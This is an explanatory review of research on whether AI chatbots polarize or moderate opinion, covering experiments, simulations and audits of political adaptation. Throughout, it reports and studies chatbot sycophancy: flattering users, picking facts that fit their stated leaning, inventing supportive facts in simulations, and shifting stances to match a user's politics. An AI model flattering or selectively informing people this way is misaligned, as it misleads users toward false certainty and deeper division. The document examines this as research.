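*How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, gives a reason to expect AI answers to be fairly good as well as similar (quoted at length in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). AI companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers make a model harder to sell and can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. As Vox puts it, a law firm won't pay for inaccurate summaries of case law, however entertaining they are. A social media company, by contrast, makes more money from a flat-Earth video than from an astrophysics lecture if the video draws a bigger audience.

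Williams also thinks chatbots are better messengers than human experts. A chatbot can address a person's specific doubts for as long as they like, without sounding superior, and they can concede a point without anyone else knowing. This fits Velez and Liu's experiments, in which civil arguments softened people's attitudes but hostile ones mostly didn't.

According to the news site Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of chatbots. The argument about incentives also depends on who is paying. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, point out that OpenAI began showing ads to ChatGPT's free users in February 2026, and that within six weeks the ads were bringing in money at a rate of over $100 million a year. OpenAI says the ads don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel worry instead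 that a company that depends on advertising needs people to keep coming back, and that people may come back more readily to a chatbot that agrees with them.

### The Financial Times analysis

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a March 2026 Financial Times article, John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the chatbots' influence. He used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans.

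Grok pulled conversations toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them toward the center-left, all by similar amounts. This pushed most people slightly to one side, but every model moved the most extreme users on both the left and right toward the center. Burn-Murdoch reports that this remained true when the chatbots knew a user's politics, and after he accounted for partisans choosing different chatbots. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism.

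No real users took part, however. According to a critique by the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, assigned half of them beliefs based on the survey, and had them talk to the chatbots. He then calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the original opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's reply. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure is based on a study of chatbots that were instructed to persuade people, unlike ordinary chatbots.

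The formula matters more than the exact percentage. Suppose two users start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale. The table shows where they end up if the chatbot gives both the same replies, leans somewhat toward each user's view, or gives replies more extreme than the users' own views.

| Chatbot's replies to the two users | Users' final opinions | Gap (from 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 and 45 | 17 and 81 | 64 |
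| 30 and 60 | 14 and 84 | 70 |
| 5 and 95 | 9 and 91 | 82 |

The gap between users can grow only if the chatbot's replies are further apart than the users were. Changing the weight in the formula would change the size of the effect but not its direction. The formula also assumes that everyone moves toward the chatbot's reply, so it can't detect people who ignore the chatbot or react against it. The analysis is therefore useful evidence about what chatbots tell people with different politics, but it provides very little evidence about how those people respond.

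The scale is also open to question. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, argues that the survey questions exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, so that the "far left" end of the scale is roughly where Barack Obama stood. If so, some of the people the chatbots drew away from an extreme held fairly ordinary Democratic views.

Chatbots also don't all move people in the same direction. Two people who both start at 50 would end up at 52 and 48 if one used a chatbot whose replies were at 60 and the other used one at 40. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both sides. Brookings, a think tank, tested seven chatbots and found that some newer ones on conservative social media sites were making the field more politically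 divided, though they performed unevenly. The argument for convergence gets weaker if people start choosing chatbots by political leaning, as they do with news channels.

### An experiment with 30 decisions

Much better evidence comes from an experiment with real people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or supply support for its user.

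Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults online and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, people had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would probably double on the way but might get lost. In others, they estimated a tax bill, forecast the stock market, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from an earlier study by other economists, so they couldn't pick tasks that suited their hypothesis.

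Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice right away. For another third, they first talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, and for the rest they talked to one that had an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both chatbots ran on OpenAI models, either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

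The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might bear on the decisions and had another language model record which ones came up in each conversation. Human raters largely agreed with that model's ratings. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. In all 30 tasks, it also agreed with and flattered users on average.

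To measure polarization, they compared the average final choice of people who had leaned toward a higher amount with that of people who had leaned toward a lower one. The table gives the results in standard deviations so that dollars, percentages and ratings can be compared.

| | Effect on people leaning higher | Effect on people leaning lower | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | | | 1.03 |
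| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Coppock usually finds parallel updating, but here the groups converged, even though the chatbot gave each group a mix of arguments tilted toward what its members already thought.

The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was statistically significant in only ten of them, at a lenient 10% level. It grew significantly at that level in one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The change in the gap did not clearly differ between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with and without a right answer.

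The more sycophantic chatbot, which flattered people heavily, removed most of the benefit but didn't drive people apart. Compared with no advice, its effect on the gap between them was too small to distinguish from zero.

Few experts predicted these results. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. Of these, 82.3% predicted polarization. Only six correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

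Conlon and Schwardmann used a smaller estimate, 0.13, for the comparison with the experts. Three of the tasks were yes-or-no choices, where someone who had already chosen "yes" could only stay there or switch to "no", so even random changes of mind would narrow the gap. For those tasks, the smaller estimate instead uses how sure people were that "yes" was right, so it is probably the safer one to rely on.

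Choices also converged more clearly than the beliefs behind them. Conlon and Schwardmann asked how confident people were that the best decision lay on one side of a threshold, such as above $1.50 in the gift task. On this measure the gap fell by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. Someone might send $2.00 instead of $2.40 after talking to the chatbot and be just as sure that the best gift was above $1.50.

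### Why a flattering advisor might still moderate people

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that this happened because the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. People who lean one way have usually thought of the reasons for it already. Suppose someone who favors a generous gift has four reasons in mind, all in favor. If a chatbot then offers five reasons for the gift and three against, which is close to the real ratio, it might repeat those four and add one new reason for the gift and three against. Fishkin and colleagues explained the convergence at their Dallas weekend in much the same way.

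People may also discount praise. If an advisor approves of 90% of good plans and 70% of bad ones, a good plan is only about 1.3 times as likely as a bad one to win approval, but one-third as likely to draw an objection. Someone who is 70% sure that a plan is good should therefore become 75% sure after approval, but only about 44% sure after an objection. This discounting works only if the person knows how easily the advisor approves. A third suggestion is that a little flattery makes people more willing to listen to the rest of the advice.

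There is some direct evidence that people learn from AI advice. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. They also became more certain of their decisions, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign that they found the advice informative. But the increase in certainty is weak evidence of learning, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty even more while improving accuracy less, which suggests that agreement alone can make people feel well informed.

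The rival explanations fit the results less well. If people had seen through the flattery and reacted against it, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moderated their views more, but it moderated them less. If they had only needed more time to think, what the chatbot said shouldn't have mattered. If the conversation had only confused them, their answers wouldn't have become more accurate.

### Whether companies will sell more flattery

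A company could still build a chatbot worse than the ordinary one in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them favored the user's leaning, but about two-thirds did so less than that chatbot, and there was no clear trend since 2024.

Participants also showed little demand for extra flattery. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. They didn't seek out AI advice for the decisions where it was most polarizing. People who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less, so heavy users did not seem especially easy to flatter.

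This answers only part of Brady and Finkel's worry. The differences in ratings were tiny, and people earning a bonus for staying "engaged and on-topic" may want different things from a chatbot than people who open it after an argument. The conversations lasted about three minutes, the chatbot had no memory of earlier ones, and participants made their final choices immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show what months of agreeable conversation would do or whether the convergence lasts.

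Few of the decisions involved anyone's identity, either. People are unlikely to lose friends over a tax estimate, so the experiment barely tests Kahan and colleagues' theory. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where identity is at stake.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether AI advice can shift beliefs that people care about. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The participants then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

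Later studies have extended this finding. Vox reports several in which talking to a chatbot made people less skeptical of the scientific consensus on climate change or vaccine safety. A study published in Science examined what makes chatbots persuasive by having nearly 77,000 people discuss over 700 political topics with 19 models. According to AEI, an American think tank, chatbots that made many factual claims changed people's opinions more. LSE, the London university, reports that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more convincing, and mattered much more than giving it personal information about the user.

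As Brady and Finkel point out, the chatbots that reduced conspiracy beliefs were built by researchers to challenge people. Ordinary AI advisors have no such instruction. The conspiracy experiments show that a chatbot can move strong beliefs when instructed to, while Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot moderates decisions people don't feel strongly about. Experiments conflict on how an ordinary chatbot affects strong political beliefs.

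### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The study in Science also found that messages dense with factual claims persuaded people whether or not the claims were accurate. If people follow a chatbot even when it is wrong, it could bring them to agree on something false.

Williams accepts this. Hvylya quotes his warning that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the variety of views in society. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, expects chatbots to favor conventional wisdom over minority views, some of which will prove right. Television also favored conventional wisdom. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could have said the same things on air without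 trouble.

Shared advice also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose five friends each consult a different source that is right 80% of the time, and the sources make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 94% of the time, and when one source is wrong, disagreement with the others will usually reveal it. If all five instead ask one chatbot with the same accuracy, they will be right 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, they will all be wrong, and each will hear four people confirm the mistake. Glaeser and Sunstein describe the same problem in a group whose members have all read the same newspaper article.

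Asking a second chatbot helps less than it seems to, because models trained on similar text may share the same errors. Agreement between Grok and Perplexity is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between Grok and human fact-checkers, who can call a witness or check a document. Vox warns that chatbots are taking revenue from the news organizations that do this work.

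## The case that AI advice pushes people apart

Chatbots could push people apart by giving different users different answers. Suppose there are a hundred relevant facts about a gun law, sixty in its favor and forty against. A newspaper that prints ten of them gives every reader the same ten. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might give a supporter ten of the sixty favorable facts and an opponent ten of the forty unfavorable ones. Every fact would be true and come from the same body of evidence, but the two users would learn very different things.

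The effect is like that of the selective search Taber and Lodge observed, except that their students could see when they were choosing an argument from the National Rifle Association. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may not realize that the answer leaves anything out.

### A flattering chatbot and an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled this process mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain why some people become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One such person was Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was "trapped in a false universe". The user in their model, by contrast, follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

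In their example, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If her probability that vaccines are dangerous is 0.6, she has a 60% chance of saying they are dangerous and a 40% chance of saying they are safe.
2. The chatbot looks up two new facts, such as the day's headlines. Each is either reassuring or worrying.
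3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, whether or not it is true.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Vaccines are safe in the simulations, so each fact has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being worrying. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed. A worrying fact therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of danger (3/5 divided by 2/5).

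Suppose the user starts at 0.5, says that vaccines are dangerous, and hears a worrying fact. Her odds rise from 1 to 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. That would be the right response to a fact picked at random. Her mistake is about how likely she was to hear a worrying fact in the first place:

| Type of chatbot | Chance of a worrying report if she says "dangerous" | Chance if she says "safe" |
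|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% |
| Sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% |

Both facts are reassuring 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). In the other 64% of cases, the truthful sycophant can find a worrying fact.

Her probability of danger, p, is now 0.6, so she is more likely to say "dangerous" in the next round, and therefore more likely to hear another worrying fact. The truthful sycophant gives her a worrying fact with probability 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p). When p is above about 0.71, this probability is more than one half, so her confidence in the danger tends to grow, even though vaccines are safe and everything she hears is true. She will be over 99% sure of danger once she has heard twelve more worrying facts than reassuring ones.

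Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flattered to one that always did. The simulated users all reasoned in the same way and began by thinking vaccines were as likely to be dangerous as safe. With an impartial chatbot, almost none became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. With one that always flattered and could invent facts, half became that sure vaccines were dangerous, and the other half became just as sure they were safe.

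Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled people less often than the sycophantic chatbot, so the harm came partly from replies following the user's views.

They then tried two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowered the risk but did not remove it. They also warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she had to work out how sycophantic it was while learning about vaccines. The warning helped most against the most sycophantic chatbots, because their replies followed her opinions so closely that she soon stopped trusting them. A chatbot that flattered her half the time or less could still mislead her, because its replies were informative enough to be worth following.

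Even with both remedies, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Selectively chosen facts misled the warned user more often than made-up ones did, probably because selection is harder to detect. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his beliefs kept spiraling.

The model leaves out everything else the user might learn. Someone who also reads the news or talks to a doctor regularly gets facts that don't depend on what she last told the chatbot. The rate of sycophancy in real chatbots is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. But Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that this study also counted cases in which a chatbot dropped a wrong answer after the user objected. Batista and Griffiths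 (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that the chatbots switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

### Growing surer without learning anything

Batista and Griffiths analyze a slightly milder kind of flattery. Their chatbot gives the user the kind of evidence she would typically see if her stated opinion were true, rather than looking for the most supportive fact. They prove that, on average, such a chatbot doesn't change its users' beliefs.

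The vaccine example shows why. A user who puts the probability of danger at 0.6 has, by her own estimate, a 0.52 chance of hearing a worrying fact (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). That would raise her probability to 0.69, while a reassuring fact would lower it to 0.50. The average is 0.52 × 0.69 + 0.48 × 0.50, or 0.60, where she started. With an impartial chatbot, users would on average move toward the truth.

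But if a hundred users started at 0.6 and kept talking, about 60 would eventually become almost certain that vaccines are dangerous and about 40 almost certain that they are safe. A survey that recorded only the average would show no change, although the group had split in two.

Batista and Griffiths tested whether real people grow overconfident in this way by having 557 of them play a guessing game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people in such games guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". That guess seems right if the chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, but 2, 8, 14 would rule it out. People gave their guess and their confidence in it three times, and the chatbot showed them new numbers in between.

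| How the chatbot chose new numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers at random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. In the random group, 16% of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. The more serious limitation is that nobody had a stake in the rule or an opponent who believed in a different one. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can make people overconfident, but it didn't test whether two opposing groups would move further apart.

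### How much real chatbots adapt

Chatbots can adapt to what a user says in a conversation, and some also remember earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test of the effect of memory just before the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. They put the same questions to each user's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. One question was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans) without being told which answers were personalized.

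Memory had a small effect, moving answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own side. If it moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers by the same amount, it would put them about a sixth of a point apart on the judges' seven-point scale. ChatGPT told people outright how to vote only twice in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

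The results are preliminary. Tameez (2026), covering an earlier version of the audit for Nieman Lab, reported that the answers differed in structure, including how they cited government websites, but the later version finds no substantial difference in sources. The audit may also understate personalization, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team at MIT is studying the same question. One of its leaders, Adam Berinsky, advised voters not to treat AI as a neutral source, but the team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias.

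*AI Pandering*, a March 2026 audit by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, found much more adaptation. A DeepSeek model played five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, who argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The characters never stated their ideology, but their opinions made it fairly obvious. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots moved toward the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and books to different characters. For example, 98% of Grok's recommendations of Naomi Klein, a left-wing writer, went to the progressive activist.

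The chatbots had far more to adapt to in these conversations than in the Princeton questions. The characters made a consistent political case over many messages, whereas a real user's history may consist mostly of recipes and work emails. Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit on the effect in ordinary use. They also tested GPT-4o, which is older than the models people were using by the midterms.

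The two teams also measured different things. Bisbee and colleagues' figure for agreement depends on the DeepSeek model, which ended each conversation when it judged that it had persuaded the chatbot or never would. Many of the characters' positions were also easy to accept. A chatbot could agree with one user that American elections are "overwhelmingly secure" and with another that questioning elections is legitimate, without contradicting itself.

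When Bisbee and colleagues ended the conversations with plain factual questions, the differences were smaller. ChatGPT denied that vaccines do more harm than good almost every time, whatever the character's politics. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, it gave the far-right character a flat "no" 60% to 70% of the time, and centrists and liberals over 85% of the time. In other replies to the conservative characters, it typically acknowledged "concerns" before saying there was no good evidence.

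The two audits contradict each other less than they appear to, because chatbots seem to adapt strongly to a user who argues for a position but only slightly to one who asks a neutral question.

Bisbee and colleagues also looked at 7,674 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary on a scale from liberal ("undocumented worker") to conservative ("illegal immigrant"). A one-point difference in the user's score went with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. This shows that ChatGPT adopts users' wording, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT takes their side, since it is natural to answer a question in the terms it was asked.

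### What flattery does to people's opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested whether chatbots' replies change what people think, using three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. For some, the chatbot was instructed to validate their views. For others, it was instructed to question them or given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

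Iyer found that the flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher, while the questioning one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. If people on both sides talked to the flattering chatbot and became 2.68 points more extreme, the gap between them would grow by about 5.4 points. That is a modest change, but it would take only one brief conversation.

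The ordinary chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot moved people's choices closer together even though it favored their initial leanings. The experiments on political opinions therefore show that AI advice can polarize people when someone has told the chatbot to flatter them, but they do not show that ordinary chatbots have this effect.

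The third experiment looked at which part of flattery matters. Some chatbots supplied facts and others only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, the flattering one left people with more extreme attitudes than the questioning one did. Validation without facts made the conversation more enjoyable but did not produce this difference. This supports Chandra and colleagues' claim that a chatbot can mislead people just by choosing which facts to tell them.

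Personal quarrels may be a clearer case than politics, because the people involved often want someone to take their side. Suppose two flatmates fall out over money and each describes the dispute to a chatbot. If it tells both of them that they are right, they will be further from settling it than before. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an earlier version of the work compared a flattering chatbot with a deliberately unflattering one. That comparison doesn't show whether the flatmates would have been better off without a chatbot.

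### Unequal trust and separate chatbots

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer could also widen a gap if one side trusts it more than the other does, as in the earlier example about trust in sources. Some American conservatives distrust the main chatbots. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, told Fox News that they rely disproportionately on left-wing media, though he praised Grok for letting users see its sources. This is one campaigner's opinion and doesn't show what conservatives in general think. But Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a wider political fight, in which President Trump has attacked "woke AI" and OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies meant to show that their models are not ideologically biased.

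Conservatives may have some reason for their suspicion. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 5,376 real debates from Debate.org as conversations with four language models from the Qwen and Llama families. By the end of the conversations, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 39.0% of the time, compared with 15.5% for right-wing users and 3.3% for radical right-wing users.

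Those users mostly defended different positions, so the models might have favored left-wing positions rather than left-wing users. Elbouanani and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated users and assigned their positions, so users with different politics could defend the same one. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it gives the state too much power. When users defended a conservative position, the models accepted the argument 37.0% of the time from left-wing users and 10.8% of the time from radical right-wing users. The users still gave different reasons, though, so the models may have favored left-wing reasons rather than left-wing people. The study also didn't include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

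The models agreed with some users far more than others, so this is not simply flattery, and its effect on polarization isn't obvious. As a rough guide, suppose a chatbot flattered everyone on the left and questioned everyone on the right, with the effects that Rathje and colleagues measured. Left-wing users would move 2.68 points further left, and right-wing users would move 2.28 points left, toward the middle. The gap would grow by only 0.4 points, so the two groups would update nearly in parallel.

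But people may not keep using a chatbot that questions them. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the questioning chatbot as highly biased and preferred talking to the flattering one, which they saw as unbiased. If right-wing users switched to a chatbot that agreed with them, both camps would be using flattering chatbots, and the gap would grow by 5.4 points instead of 0.4.

Building such a chatbot looks feasible. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of two Qwen models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose content leans further to the right. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely to do so. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after training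 on Wikipedia and almost zero after training on Grokipedia.

Chatbots already differ in their politics. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a study in which the design studio Convovo asked models from two companies to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. They agreed less than 10% of the time. Grok's searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers.

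However, Convovo told the models not to hedge and queried them through the companies' developer interfaces. OpenAI says the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and the Princeton audit supports this, since ChatGPT rarely recommended a candidate in it. A voter who asks an ordinary question will probably get a much less partisan answer. Convovo also studied only the models, so its results don't show whether Republicans and Democrats are choosing different models.

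## Why experiments on AI conversation disagree

Ordinary chatbots drew people's choices closer together across Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 decisions, but another large experiment found no such effect on policy questions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals from 0 to 10, talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes, and rate the proposals again. They took their 65 proposals from deliberative polls conducted between 2019 and 2023 to compare a chatbot's effect with a poll's. About half the proposals concerned how chatbots themselves should behave, and the rest concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules.

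Each participant talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models' only extra instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. A quarter of the participants, the control group, chatted about travel instead.

Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, a pattern that did not appear in the travel group. But opinions did not come closer together after the chatbot conversations.

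| Change on the 0–10 scale | Chatbot conversations | Deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, US policy questions | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Standard deviation, questions about chatbots | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Gap between average Democrat and average Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The rise in the standard deviation is weak evidence that chatbots drive people apart. It was statistically significant compared with people's earlier answers, but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). The experiment gives better evidence that the chatbots did not bring people together.

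The results look like Coppock's parallel updating. Opinions shifted in the same direction as in the polls, both within each party and among people with different starting opinions. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the two sides moved toward each other. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, because all six models had very similar effects.

### Choices, attitudes and right answers

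Conlon and Schwardmann mostly measured choices, while Hewitt and colleagues measured attitudes toward a policy. Choices may be easier to shift, but attitudes can converge too, at least when a chatbot argues against people's views. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans. After a chatbot opposed their most polarized views, participants ended up less extreme than those who had chatted about something nonpolitical.

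Whether a question has a right answer doesn't explain the experiments' different results well. A chatbot with access to tax tables can pull high and low guesses toward the same figure, which it can't do for a question about fairness. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants converged about as much on decisions without a right answer. Old party loyalties don't explain the difference well either. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, opinions spread out just as much on how chatbots should behave, which isn't a traditional dispute between Democrats and Republicans.

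The form of the question may matter more. In most of the 30 decisions, people chose an amount, which can be too high or too low. If some people plan to give a stranger $0.50 and others $2.50, a chatbot can remind the first group of the case for generosity and the second of the case for caution, drawing both toward the middle. For many of the policy proposals, people instead supported or opposed one fixed change, such as cutting the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15%. A good argument for the cut should raise support on both sides.

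Neither team tested this explanation. In the decision most like the policy proposals, people rated a policy that would raise incomes and cause inflation, but one task is too little evidence to judge the explanation.

### Two ways to measure spread

Conlon and Schwardmann grouped people by their initial leaning and compared the two groups' average choices. Hewitt and colleagues mainly measured the standard deviation, which depends on every individual's final position. The gap between the group averages can shrink while the standard deviation grows, or the reverse.

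Suppose four people rate a policy at 2, 4, 6 and 8. After they talk to a chatbot, their ratings, in the same order, are 1, 6, 4 and 9. The average for the two original opponents has risen from 3 to 3.5, and the average for the two supporters has fallen from 7 to 6.5, so the gap between the camps has shrunk from 4 to 3. But the overall spread, measured by the standard deviation, has grown from 2.24 to 2.92. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge in a footnote that their measure and the overall spread can diverge when most people start out leaning the same way.

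Individuals' ratings did change in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots, although some of this may just be inconsistency in how people answer the same question twice. If opinions start with a standard deviation of 3 and everyone then moves one point up or down at random, the standard deviation rises by about 0.16, to √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, even though the chatbot has pushed people toward neither the extremes nor the middle.

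The standard deviation can also rise because undecided people take a side, which Kuhn and Lao did not count as genuine polarization. Hewitt and colleagues may have encouraged side-taking by suggesting an opening message that asked the chatbot to help users explore their own views. Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't have detected side-taking, because they made everyone choose a leaning before the conversation.

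Still, the choice of measure can't fully explain why the experiments disagree. If a chatbot moved everyone a fifth of the way toward the same point, the standard deviation and the gap between the parties would both shrink by a fifth, but neither fell.

Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could easily test how much the measure matters. They could sort the participants by initial opinion and calculate Conlon and Schwardmann's measure, using the travel group as the comparison. If the original supporters and opponents had converged, much of the conflict would disappear.

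### What researchers compare the chatbot with

The choice of control group can also make an effect look larger or smaller. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested, in an experiment with 811 participants, a chatbot instructed to move people toward the middle of a seven-point scale on American support for Ukraine. Polarization ended up about 20 percentage points lower than in the control group, and the difference was still statistically significant a month later.

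But the control group also talked to a chatbot about Ukraine, and Walter had told that chatbot to make people "feel validated in their opinions" and more confident in them. The 20 points could therefore come from the first chatbot moderating people's views, the second hardening them, or both. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* gives some reason to expect hardening, since chatbots with similar instructions made people's attitudes more extreme.

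Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared people's opinions with their earlier answers. Polarization fell by about 10 points with each of three methods: a persuasive chatbot, a human persuader working for a $1 bonus, and a page of written arguments. But Walter had excluded everyone who started at the midpoint of the scale. Some of the remaining people had probably answered slightly away from the middle by chance and would have drifted back without any persuasion. This may explain part of the 10-point fall, although it wouldn't affect the comparison between the three methods.

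Control groups don't explain why the two large experiments disagree, because both compared chatbot users with people who had not discussed the question.

### Hearing the other side

People in a deliberative poll talk to people who disagree with them, while a chatbot user talks only to the chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

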